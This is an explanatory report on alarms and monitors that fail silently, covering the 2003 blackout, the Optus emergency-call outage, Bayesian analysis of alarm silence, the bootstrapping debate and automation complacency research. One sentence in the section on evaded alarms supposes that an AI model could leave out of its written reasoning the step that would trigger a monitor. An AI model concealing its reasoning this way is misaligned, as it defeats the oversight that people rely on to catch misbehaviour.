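# When an alarm fails silently: the limits of monitoring and warning systems

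## What is a silent alarm failure, and why can the alarm not report it?

An alarm is any system that monitors for a condition and gives a signal when it finds it. Examples include smoke detectors, cockpit warning horns, hospital heart monitors, drug tests for athletes, and computer programs that check the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) model for signs of misbehaviour. A silent alarm failure occurs when an alarm loses its ability to detect the condition or to signal it, and nothing indicates the loss. The people who rely on the alarm get no signal, just as they would if all were well.

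People usually install an alarm so that they can stop watching for a danger themselves. If the alarm breaks down with a noise or a warning light, they can go back to watching. If it breaks down silently, nobody watches because everyone assumes the alarm still works.

### From the event to the person

Most alarms work in four steps. A sensor measures a physical quantity or reads a stream of data. A decision rule, often just a threshold, determines which readings call for a signal. The alarm then sends the signal, which may be a horn, a light, a log entry or a message to a pager. Finally, a person has to notice the signal, understand it and act on it.

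Any of these can fail without a sign. In a domestic smoke alarm, a dust cover that builders forgot to remove keeps smoke away from the sensor. If the threshold is too high, a smouldering fire does not trigger the alarm. A corroded contact keeps the horn silent even though the circuit has triggered it. Or the horn sounds, but the occupant ignores it after years of false alarms from burnt toast. Until the day of the fire, the alarm looks the same in all four cases.

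A miss is a real event for which the alarm gives no signal, and a false alarm is a signal when there is no event. Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of real events that the alarm signals. Suppose that 100 fires break out in a year in buildings with a certain detector, and the detector signals 95 of them. Its sensitivity is 95 percent. If the sensors age and the detector signals only 70 of the next year's 100 fires, it has undergone degradation, a partial loss of reliability in which an alarm still works in some cases but misses more than before. The detector's log for the second year holds 70 correct alarms and no entry for the other 30 fires, so an owner who reads only the log will conclude that there were fewer fires.

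Computer scientists classify failures slightly differently. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avizienis et al. separate signalled failures, where a mechanism detects the loss of service and gives a warning, from unsignalled ones. They add that the detecting mechanism can itself fail, either by warning of a loss that has not happened or by giving no warning of one that has. They use "silent failure" only for a system that delivers no output at all, such as a computer that stops sending messages to its network. That kind of silence can be fairly easy to spot if other machines expect the messages. This report also uses the term for an alarm that keeps producing normal-looking output while it misses events, which is harder to catch.

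### Dead, switched off, blind, drifted or evaded

An alarm that misses events without a sign can be in one of five conditions, and they call for different remedies.

A dead alarm signals nothing, whatever happens, because one of its links has broken. A flat battery is the everyday case.

A working alarm may also be switched off, which is dangerous when someone did it for a good reason and then forgot. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes an example from the day a large part of eastern North America lost power. The Midwest ISO (MISO), which coordinated the region's grid reliability, ran a program called a state estimator every five minutes. It combined raw measurements into a consistent picture of the grid, and a companion program used that picture to warn of overloads that would follow if another line or power plant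 failed. At about 12:15 the estimator's result had too large an error, so an analyst turned off the five-minute trigger while he looked for the fault. He found it, ran both programs by hand, got good results by 13:07, and went to lunch with the trigger still off. Someone noticed at about 14:40, but a further data problem kept the two programs from returning to full automatic operation until 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

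When an alarm misses only one class of cases, the failure is harder to notice because the alarm still works for everything else. In September 2025 the Australian telephone company Optus upgraded a firewall shortly after midnight, and calls to the emergency number, Triple Zero, began to fail in several states. RNZ (2025), the New Zealand broadcaster, reported that the upgrade shut down key equipment without redirecting calls, and that the error affected ordinary and emergency calls differently. Australia's Department of Infrastructure later released a draft of the company's first account under freedom-of-information law. According to the draft, ordinary calls were connecting, national call volumes looked normal, and no alarm alerted Optus to the failed emergency calls. Optus learned how serious the problem was from a customer at around 13:30. The news agency AAP reported that 455 of 605 emergency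 calls failed, which is a large share of emergency calls but a very small share of all calls nationally.

That first account understated the company's failings. An independent review found that a network operations centre had received early alerts, which Optus and its contractor Nokia attributed to the upgrade work, AAP reported. Five people had also told an Optus call centre that they could not reach Triple Zero, but the call centre did not pass on their complaints. In a statement among the papers from the Department of Infrastructure, the chief executive explained that the call centre had no warning signs to go by because the company had not yet detected the failures in its network. The lack of an alarm thus became a reason not to act on callers' reports of the very failures the monitoring had missed.

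A drifted alarm still responds to the right kind of event, but its readings or threshold have shifted, so it signals later or less often than it used to. Software can drift too. Avizienis et al. describe "software aging", in which a long-running program accumulates small errors, such as rounding errors or memory that it never releases, until its performance suffers. Sometimes the events change instead of the alarm, as when a program trained on last year's frauds has to detect this year's. Machine-learning researchers call this change distribution shift.

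Lastly, the thing an alarm watches may evade it. A burglar steps over the beam, or an athlete times a dose so it clears before the test. If a monitor reads only an AI model's written reasoning, the model could leave out the step that would trigger the alarm. Every component of the alarm may be working, so an engineer who inspects only the alarm may find nothing wrong.

Each kind of failure needs a different test. Any real event will expose a dead or disabled alarm. To expose blindness, the tester has to choose an event from the class the alarm misses, and to expose drift, an event faint enough to fall near the threshold. Testing for evasion means working out how someone would try to avoid detection. An alarm can therefore pass an easy test every week and still miss the events that matter.

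### What an alarm can and cannot report about itself

Many alarms report some of their own faults. A smoke detector, for example, chirps when its battery runs low. But this self-reporting has two limits, which better engineering pushes back but does not remove.

One reason an alarm cannot always report its own failure is that the report may need the part that has failed. A smoke alarm's low-battery chirp needs some remaining charge and a working sounder, so an alarm with no battery cannot chirp. Similarly, a program that posts warnings cannot post a warning that it has stopped running. Designers can give the reporting function its own hardware and power supply, which helps a good deal, but the separate unit can also fail.

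The other limit is that an alarm has no information about an event it fails to detect. If smoke never reaches the sensor, its readings are the same in a burning house as in a quiet one, and any self-check based on those readings gives the same result. The detector could log the miss as it happened only by detecting the fire, in which case it would have sounded. People do notice false alarms, because they get out of bed, find no fire and complain, so most organisations may well know much more about their false alarms than their misses.

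An alarm can report its own fault when the fault puts the equipment into a state it could never be in while working properly. A circuit that always carries a small current reveals a broken wire at once, because the current stops. A loss of mains power can release a spring-loaded switch that rings a battery-powered bell. A room temperature reading of 900 degrees is obviously a thermometer fault. But if the thermometer reads 21 degrees in a room that is at 60, a self-check can't detect the fault, because a working thermometer would show 21 degrees on most days.

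More instruments can narrow this gap. MISO's state estimator, for example, could be checked for errors because the laws of physics tie the flows and voltages on a grid together. On the day of the blackout, the program still listed one line as in service when it was out, and the mismatch with other measurements revealed the error. This is close to the best that self-reporting can do, but it required many overlapping measurements and a physical model, and it showed only that some of the data conflicted. The estimator failed again that afternoon because of a different line, and at 15:29 the staff were still trying to solve the model with that line marked as in service. A wrong reading that agreed with all the others would have gone undetected.

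### Bainbridge's question

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote *Ironies of Automation* (1983) about chemical plants and similar processes, where engineers were handing control to computers and leaving human operators to watch. She cited vigilance studies going back to 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm with a sound signal to detect rare faults. This, she wrote, "raises the question of who notices when the alarm system is not working properly".

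Bainbridge gave reasons why operators cannot be relied on to notice a silent alarm failure. They do not monitor a machine effectively once it has behaved acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also saw a deeper problem in the limits of what operators can know. If a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a decision, then asking a human to check whether the decision is right sets what she called an impossible task.

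She advised that operators who must notice an unlikely event quickly need artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". She did not present this as a full answer. She warned that too many flashing red lights confuse people, and she asked how an operator using computer-generated displays would monitor whether the computer was working. An alarm on an alarm raises the same question about the second alarm, which is still worth adding if it is simpler than the first and has less to go wrong.

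Bainbridge also wanted machines to fail visibly. Engineers of the time admired "graceful degradation", the way a tired or overloaded person gets gradually worse instead of stopping suddenly. Bainbridge thought it a bad model for computers, because a gradual decline is hard to monitor, and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Automatic control makes the decline even harder to notice. If a pipe slowly clogs and the controller keeps opening the valve to compensate, the flow looks steady until the valve can open no further. The drawback of obvious failure is that a system that stops at the first sign of trouble also stops when it could have kept working usefully, which nobody wants in an aircraft. But an alarm that everybody knows is dead is often safer than a weak one they still trust.

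### The blackout of 14 August 2003

An example came from a control room in Ohio twenty years after her paper. Shortly after 16:00 on 14 August 2003, a string of line failures in northern Ohio spread out of control, and the outage affected an area with an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The first important lines to fail belonged to FirstEnergy, an electricity company. Its operators watched the grid through an energy management system, a group of computers that collects measurements, displays them and raises an alarm when equipment changes state or passes a limit.

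The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the alarm program then stalled while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it and overflowed its memory buffers. Most of the system kept working. It continued to collect correct measurements and send them to MISO and a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), while FirstEnergy's own operators received no alarms. FirstEnergy's alarm system had no alarm for its own failure, although such alarms are possible and North American rules now require them for alarm processors.

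When the main server failed at 14:41, its software moved automatically to a standby machine. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the standby machine failed 13 minutes later.

The failure was not entirely silent, because both servers sent automatic pages to the computer support staff as they failed. The staff started work on the servers but did not tell the control room. At 15:08 they finished restarting the main server. The start-up diagnostics correctly showed that all the expected processes were running, but the alarm process was not producing any alarms. The technicians did not check with the operators whether alarms were arriving again, which would have been a better test than the diagnostics.

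The control room's strip charts, which recorded the state of the system in ink on moving paper, also showed visible signs of the failure. While the servers were down, the paper kept scrolling but the pens stayed at the last valid measurement, drawing flat lines. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed. Each value was plausible, and only the lack of fluctuation showed that something was wrong. A few charts took their data straight from instruments and kept working, but they mainly showed the frequency of the current, which was little help.

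At 14:32 AEP telephoned FirstEnergy about a line between the two companies that had briefly disconnected and come back. FirstEnergy's operators had seen nothing at their end. They discussed the call with some concern at 14:51, but dropped the matter because nothing in their own control room confirmed it. At 15:19 AEP called again with confirmation from the site. The FirstEnergy operator replied that they had received no trouble or alarms and so saw no problem. By then, one of FirstEnergy's main lines had been out of service for about 14 minutes. Because FirstEnergy's broken alarm had shown nothing, AEP's staff decided a minute after the second call to treat the evidence from their own working equipment as a "fluke" and looked for another explanation.

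Two more main lines failed, at 15:32 and 15:41. At 15:42 an operator told the support staff that nothing seemed to be updating and that "we've got something seriously sick". The Task Force treats this as the first evidence that anybody in the control room had recognised the fault, 88 minutes after the last alarm. An operator's log does have an entry for 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it at the time or added it later.

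General Electric, which made the software, took about eight weeks to find out why the program had stalled. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* explains that two processes gained write access to the same data at the same moment, a fault called a race condition, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds. A manager at the company told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours in service without triggering the bug, and he doubted that more testing would have found it, though he had an obvious interest in thinking so. In the same article, Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, complained that makers of critical systems ignore a large body of research on robust software. FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the alarm program had failed before, in other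 ways. Even if nobody could have foreseen this particular bug, the staff had good reason to expect the alarms to stop again.

The loss of alarms was one of several causes of the blackout. The Task Force sorted the causes into four groups, and the alarms fall under one of them, FirstEnergy's poor awareness of the state of its own grid. The company had also failed to study how vulnerable the Cleveland and Akron area was to low voltage. It had let trees grow into the space under its lines, which took the three main lines out of service at loads within their emergency ratings. The organisations that should have backed it up, including MISO, lacked the tools and procedures to do so.

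Working alarms would have given the operators more time. The first main line failed at 15:05, and the line whose loss set off the wider collapse failed at 16:05. The investigators' modelling indicates that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the 16:05 failure would have prevented the blackout. This looks possible with an hour's warning, but FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for cutting demand and had never trained its operators on a simulator for such an emergency. The operators had about 24 minutes between 15:42, when one of them reported the alarm fault, and the 16:05 failure, but they did not begin cutting demand by hand.

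## How much does an alarm's silence tell you?

An alarm's silence is evidence that all is well, but weaker evidence than its sensitivity suggests. Manufacturers measure sensitivity on working alarms, and the one on the wall may be dead. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters:

P(hazard | silence) = P(silence | hazard) × P(hazard) / P(silence)

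P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given".

### One silent shift

Suppose a plant has a leak of odourless gas in 1 shift out of 1,000. A working detector catches 99 percent of leaks and never gives a false alarm, but there is a 2 percent chance that the detector is dead. (The figures are invented.) During a leak, the detector stays silent if it is dead, which has probability 0.02, or if it works and misses, which has probability 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098. The two add up to 0.0298. When there is no leak, it is always silent. So:

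P(leak | silence) = (0.001 × 0.0298) / (0.001 × 0.0298 + 0.999 × 1) ≈ 0.00003

Silence cuts the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in 100,000.

Ten million shifts at plants like this one would bring 10,000 leaks. Dead detectors would miss 200 of them and working detectors 98, so about two thirds of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the detector is dead. If working detectors were ten times less likely to miss a leak, the risk after silence would fall to about 2.1 in 100,000. Halving the chance of a dead detector would lower it slightly further, to 2.0. Even if working detectors never missed a leak, the risk would still be about 2 in 100,000.

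### Why a useless alarm can score 99.9 percent

Medical researchers often report a test's negative predictive value, which is the share of negative results that are correct. For an alarm, it is the share of silences during which there is no hazard. The gas detector's negative predictive value is 99.997 percent, mostly because leaks are rare. A detector that had no battery, or one that sounded at random, would still score 99.9 percent, because 999 shifts in 1,000 have no leak.

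The percentage of silences that are correct is high for any rare event, so it is a poor measure of the alarm unless the event is common. If leaks occurred in one shift out of five, the dead detector's silence would be correct only 80 percent of the time, and the example detector's 99.3 percent. For rare events, comparing the risk before and after silence is more useful. Silence from the example detector lowers the estimated risk of a leak more than thirtyfold, while silence from the dead one leaves it unchanged.

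### A long run of silence

Continued silence is evidence that an alarm has failed, but that evidence builds very slowly if the hazard is rare. A working detector is silent in 99.901 percent of shifts and a dead one in all of them, so a single silent shift raises the chance that the detector is dead from 2 percent to 2.002 percent. The table shows how that chance grows over a run of silent shifts if the detector was either dead or working for the whole run. The last column is for a detector that, when working, also gives a false alarm in 1 percent of leak-free shifts.

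| Silent shifts in a row | Chance it is dead, no false alarms | Chance it is dead, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| 500 | 3.2% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 5.2% | 99.9% |

If a detector gives no false alarms, 1,000 silent shifts raise the chance that it is dead to only about 5 percent. That increase still doubles the risk that remains after the next silent shift, to about 6 in 100,000. A manager who takes the long quiet run as a sign that the plant has become safer overlooks this added risk.

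Even the small rise to 5 percent depends on two assumptions. The first is that leaks can pass unnoticed. If the hazard were a fire that nobody could overlook, and there had been no fires, a working alarm and a dead one would both have been silent, and the chance of a dead alarm would still be 2 percent. The second is that the manager knows how often leaks occur. Suppose instead that the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 silent shifts, the chance that the lower rate is correct has risen from 50 to 70 percent, while the chance that the detector is dead has risen only from 2 to 3 percent. It is reasonable to treat the silence mainly as evidence that leaks are rare, but the detector may still be dead.

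An outside report of a hazard raises the chance that the detector is dead much faster. If a reliable outsider reports a leak while the detector is silent, that chance jumps from 2 percent to 67 percent (0.02 divided by 0.0298). By the same reasoning, AEP's second call on the day of the 2003 blackout gave FirstEnergy's operator strong reason to suspect the alarms.

### False alarms as evidence of life

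The last column of the table looks so different because a dead detector gives no false alarms either. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per shift and three shifts a day, a working detector would give about eleven false alarms a year. After about four months of silence, the detector is as likely to be dead as working. If working detectors never gave false alarms, it would take about three and a half years of silence to reach the same odds.

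Occasional false alarms are therefore evidence that an alarm still works, and an alarm that very rarely sounds and is designed to detect a rare event provides almost no such evidence. This makes a sudden drop in false alarms ambiguous. If a building manager fits a new filter and then has a year without a false alarm, the filter may have solved the problem or blocked the sensor, and the log would look the same either way.

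A false alarm proves only that the parts it used are working. If smoke from burnt toast sets off the alarm, the sensor, the threshold and the horn all worked. But an electrical fault downstream of the sensor can sound the horn even when the sensor cannot detect smoke. An alarm that cannot detect one class of events may also still give false alarms about others. False alarms are not worth seeking as evidence, because they wear down people's attention and deliberate test signals can provide the same evidence with less harm.

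### The driver and the fuel gauge

All these calculations assumed a 2 percent chance that the detector was dead, and someone has to estimate that number. An example that philosophers have debated for more than twenty years shows what goes wrong when people estimate it from the alarm's own record.

Jonathan Vogel published the example in 2000, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes it. A driver called Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge but doesn't know whether it is reliable. She sees that it reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. She concludes from these two beliefs that the gauge was right this time. In the version in Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), she does this for ten days without ever looking in the tank, notes that the gauge has a flawless record, and concludes that it is reliable. Philosophers call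 this reasoning bootstrapping.

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum supposes that Roxanne already knows the gauge is either always right or always wrong. She would count a single reading as correct, and that would "prove" that the gauge was always right. The same problem therefore arises without generalizing from ten days, so that step is not the argument's flaw.

Vogel used the example to argue against reliabilism, the family of theories on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne reads the dial accurately, the gauge is in fact reliable, and her logic is sound. Each step meets the reliabilist's standard, so a simple reliabilist has to accept that she has learned something about her gauge, a conclusion Vogel thought absurd.

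Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects not only reliabilism but any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know that it is reliable. They can then use that knowledge to conclude that the source is reliable, which he called the problem of easy knowledge. Requiring proof of reliability first would prevent this, but it leads to a regress. Roxanne could check the gauge with a dipstick, but she would first have to know that the dipstick was reliable, and then that her eyesight was. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, nobody has infinitely many sources, so the checks eventually become circular. Knowing that a source is reliable therefore seems either too easy or impossible.

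### The replies

Some philosophers accept the circle. James Van Cleve argued that the only alternative is to give up on knowledge altogether. William Alston, writing before Vogel's example, held that if our senses are in fact reliable, their own track record can justify our belief that they are. But he admitted that crystal-ball gazing, if reliable, could be justified the same way. This, he wrote, is "to offer a stone instead of bread", because people ask about reliability in order to sort the sources they can trust from the ones they can't. An alarm's owner likewise gets no help from a check that the alarm would pass whether or not it worked.

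Other reliabilists deny that their theory approves of Roxanne's reasoning. Weatherson's *The Temporal Generality Problem* reports Hilary Kornblith's proposal to judge longer processes instead of each short step. Roxanne's whole procedure ends with "the gauge is reliable" whatever gauge she starts with, so it is a poor way to find out whether a gauge is reliable. This complaint seems right, but it is less clear that a reliabilist is entitled to make it, because somebody has to decide how long a stretch of reasoning counts as one process. Weatherson (2009), in *A Reductio for Reliabilism*, argues that Kornblith's proposal makes the problem harder. Igor Douven and Christoph Kelp argue in *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) that modest restrictions on this type of reasoning are enough to protect reliabilism. More recently, Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, claims that adding Bayesian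 tools to reliabilism solves the problem, but the dispute is still open.

Barnett thinks Roxanne goes wrong on the first day. If she has no reason to think the gauge is reliable, she isn't justified in believing that the tank is full. He compares her to a visitor to an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Asking a stranger whether he is a knight is useless, and so is asking him anything else until the visitor has some reason to trust him. Barnett's rule is strict, but the gas detector example suggests why it is sensible. If the detector had a 50 percent chance of being dead instead of 2 percent, its silence would only halve the probability of a leak.

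Melchior (2024), in *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation*, considers Roxanne trying to convince somebody else. A passenger who doubts the gauge will also suspend judgement about whether the tank is full, and so won't accept the premise Roxanne needs. Checking a thermometer against another known to be reliable avoids this problem. This explains why Roxanne's argument fails to persuade a doubter, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Roxanne herself doesn't doubt the gauge. She simply doesn't know whether it is reliable, and it still seems wrong to say that she has found out.

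Another reply uses a condition on knowledge from Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick, which requires that a person would not hold the belief if it were false. Roxanne would trust her gauge even if it were stuck, so she does not know that it is reliable. But the condition also rules out some ordinary knowledge of things nobody has yet observed. Alvin Goldman pointed to a complication when he discussed vision. If our eyes failed at random, we would notice because what we saw would be inconsistent. The same is true of instruments. A gauge that jumps from empty to full on an open road is obviously faulty, but one that always reads a quarter too high is not. A dead alarm is always silent, and this consistency is partly why its failure can go unnoticed for so long.

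### A check must be able to fail

Titelbaum's own diagnosis is the most useful for alarms. He starts from the old idea that "if an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either." He calls a procedure that breaks this rule a no-lose investigation and gives it three conditions: the investigator begins without justification for the conclusion, she knows in advance that the procedure will not give her justification for the opposite conclusion, and she knows that the procedure will justify the conclusion if it is true.

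Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has any and with convincing inventions if he has none. After an evening of stories, the king knows no more than before, even if every story was true. Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification must not imply that the king can learn anything this way. A theory can meet this requirement by, for example, denying that justification always carries over from premises to what follows from them, or holding that people can always tell when they lack justification. Philosophers dislike some of these options for other reasons.

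Before a shift, the chance that the gas detector is dead is 2 percent. If the detector sounds, the chance falls to zero, and if it stays silent, the chance rises to 2.002 percent. The average of these two chances, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must be exactly 2 percent. So no result can lower the chance of a dead alarm unless another possible result would have raised it. If a dead alarm is as likely to pass a check as a working one, passing leaves the chance at 2 percent.

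Evidence that an alarm is reliable must come from a check that could have revealed the fault in question. FirstEnergy's start-up diagnostics could presumably have revealed a missing process, but not a stalled one. A test button that powers the horn directly can reveal a broken horn, but not a blocked sensor. This practical requirement holds whichever philosophical reply is right, and Alston's concession about crystal balls shows that even a defender of circular arguments can accept it.

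Organisations can repeat Roxanne's mistake without noticing. Suppose a security team compares its alarm log with its list of incidents and finds that the alarm caught every one. If the team compiled the list from the log, the alarm would score 100 percent no matter how many break-ins it missed. A list compiled from insurance claims or stock counts could include break-ins that the alarm missed, so a good score against that list would be some evidence that the alarm works. The strength of that evidence would depend on how many break-ins the list contains.

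## Why do people keep trusting an alarm that has stopped working?

People mostly judge an alarm by what they see it do, and they see its false alarms far more often than its misses. This helps explain why users keep trusting a broken alarm. In some experiments, however, people trusted an alarm less than its reliability justified.

### Acting on the signal, relaxing in the silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer named two ways of trusting an alarm, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is taking no precautions while it is silent. One of his examples is a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. A pilot complies by dealing with the ice when the warning appears, and relies on the warning by not thinking about ice until then.

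The two should depend on different errors. False alarms lower the share of signals that are correct (the positive predictive value), and misses lower the share of silences that are correct. The table gives invented figures for a detector over 1,000 shifts, 100 of which have a leak.

| Errors in 1,000 shifts | Signals that are correct | Silences that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms, 10 misses | 90% | 1.1% |
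| 90 false alarms, 10 misses | 50% | 1.2% |
| 10 false alarms, 50 misses | 83% | 5.3% |

Eighty extra false alarms make each signal much less believable but hardly change how far a user can trust silence. Forty extra misses make a wrong silence almost five times as likely, while most signals are still correct. So a sensible user who gets many false alarms would respond to signals more slowly but still relax when the alarm is silent, while one who knows about many misses would keep watching during silence and still respond quickly to signals.

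People don't adjust this neatly. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, the experiment that first suggested the distinction, students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how good the indicator was, but those with a worthless one kept responding to it until the end of the experiment.

### False alarms damage both

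*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people's compliance and reliance are independent. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its permitted range, and the students had to report this failure. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that signalled every failure without false alarms. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

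The third group accepted only 35 percent of the false alarms, so these students had learned to question the signal. But while the aid was silent, they tracked the target less accurately than the group with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. The false alarms had made them rely less on the aid's silence, even though their aid never missed a failure.

The students whose aid missed most failures caught about 95 percent of the failures it missed, and they responded to every alert it gave. They were not significantly worse at spotting failures than the students with no aid, although a modest difference could have gone undetected in a group of seven (the researchers dropped one student). This is encouraging, but the conditions helped the students. They knew that the aid missed failures, it missed four in every five, and after each trial the screen flashed green or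 red to show whether they had been right.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), used aids that produced both false alarms and misses. Sixty students searched blurred grids of nine digits for a 3, a task meant to resemble luggage screening. Before each grid they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". For two groups the red cue was right 90 percent of the time, while the green cue was right 75 percent of the time in one group and 95 percent in the other. This difference had no significant effect on how readily the students followed the red cue. For the other two groups the green cue was right 90 percent of the time. These students relied on the green cue when the red cue was right 95 percent of the time, but showed no reliance on it when the red cue was right 75 percent of the time, even though the green cue was equally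 accurate in both groups.

One explanation for this asymmetry is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. That can't fully account for it here, because the students saw a cue in every aided trial and learned after each one whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may still pay more attention to alarms than to silences, or that they fear causing a miss, so any kind of error makes them cautious. The students were too cautious, since all four groups would have done better by simply obeying the cue.

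Neither experiment tested an alarm that stops working partway through, but the results suggest that its users may start to relax when they should worry. If false alarms keep people watching for themselves, an alarm that has gone silent removes that reason to watch.

### The complacency experiments

Aviation investigators call it complacency when someone fails to stay watchful because they assume, without good reason, that all is well. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes an early attempt to produce complacency in a laboratory. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone gave people a two-hour air traffic control task with an automated aid that failed twice. Participants responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, so the study gave little sign of lasting complacency.

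Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, thought that people might need to be busier before they became complacent. They ran two experiments with 40 people in all. In the main one, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand in a simulated flight while a computer monitored the engine gauges. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), appears to describe the same experiment, with 24 adults.

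Each ten-minute block had 16 faults, in which the pointer on one of four gauges moved off centre. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key. For some participants the computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5 percent), and for others it caught 9 (56.25 percent). For the rest it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. All participants knew that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

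The participants with the alternating computer improved quickly, and after the fourth block they caught more than 80 percent of its misses. Those with a constant computer caught far fewer, although the two groups had done about equally well when they watched the gauges without help. According to the 1993 paper, the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes. It made no significant difference whether the constant computer missed two faults per block or seven.

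For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's fault detection. The people who had worked with a constant computer got better at spotting faults but never caught up with the others. In the second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, people detected the computer's misses very efficiently whether it was constant or not. That fits the weak result from 1989 and suggests that competing work contributes to the problem as much as trust does.

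Prinzel reports that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found the same effect in 1997, and that moving the gauges to the centre of the screen did not prevent it. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects both experts and beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which includes overlooking a problem because a decision aid did not point it out.

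These findings do not justify making alarms erratic on purpose. The alternating computer missed more faults than the better constant one, and Parasuraman and colleagues tested only systems less reliable than those in real cockpits. They expected complacency to matter at 99 percent reliability too, which is plausible but an extrapolation.

### Is it wrong to check so rarely?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a fault does not prove complacency. Anyone with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and it makes sense to look least often at whatever goes wrong least often. A person who does this perfectly will still miss some faults. In their view, researchers can call an operator complacent only if they show that the operator looked less often than an ideal operator would have.

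A simple model shows how rarely an ideal operator might check a good alarm. Let λ be the number of silent failures per hour, c the cost of one check, and k the cost of each hour that a failure lasts unnoticed. Someone who checks every T hours finds a failure T/2 hours late on average. If failures are rare:

average cost per hour ≈ c/T + λkT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2c/λk). Suppose that a check takes one minute, an hour of unnoticed failure does as much harm as losing 600 minutes of work, and the alarm fails once in 1,000 hours. The best interval is then about 1.8 hours. If the alarm fails only once in 100,000 hours, the best interval is about 18 hours, and on average the operator finds a failure about nine hours after it happens instead of just under one. The total loss from checks and unnoticed failures is still ten times lower. But when the more reliable alarm does fail, investigators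 will probably find that the operator had not checked it for hours, and they may well call that complacency.

The objection to the 1993 experiment has some merit. The researchers had told participants to focus on tracking and fuel, and unless the experiment set a penalty for missing a gauge fault, nobody can say how often an ideal participant would have checked the gauges. But the objection doesn't explain why the people with the alternating computer, who had the same instructions, caught far more faults. An ideal participant would also presumably check more often when the computer missed seven faults per block than when it missed two, yet the people with the worse computer caught no larger a share of its misses. This last comparison is weak because the groups were small.

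If Moray and Inagaki are right, telling operators to be more vigilant mostly means telling them to neglect their other work. Making checks easier would do more good. In the model, reducing the effort of a check to a hundredth shortens the best interval between checks to a tenth. The model assumes that the operator knows the failure rate λ, but most operators have to guess it from experience.

### Why experience teaches so little about misses

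That experience can be one-sided. In the 1992 report, a participant who caught a fault saw the pointer jump back to the centre and stay still for a moment. If the participant overlooked the fault, the software corrected it after ten seconds. Participants therefore got feedback on the faults they caught, but could easily finish a session without knowing how many they had overlooked. This may partly explain why the people whose computer missed seven faults per block did not become more watchful.

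Feedback at work is often worse, because organisations follow up alarms but rarely check cases where no alarm sounded. A bank calls the customer when its fraud filter flags a payment, but not when the filter lets one through. Some misses come to light later, when a customer complains or a patient falls ill, but the report may go to a different department, and the miss may look like bad luck.

When a hazard is rare, even perfect feedback would come too slowly. A worker who does 220 shifts a year with the gas detector from the earlier example would see a miss about once in 450 years if the detector was working properly. If it degraded until it caught only 70 percent of hazards, the worker would still see a miss about once in 15 years. This decline would matter a great deal to a company with a thousand plants, but no single worker could learn about it from experience.

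### Alarm fatigue

Hospital staff can hear so many alarms, many of them false or unimportant, that they respond slowly or not at all. This is called alarm fatigue. When nobody responds to an alarm, the patient is as unprotected as if it had failed.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, which came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

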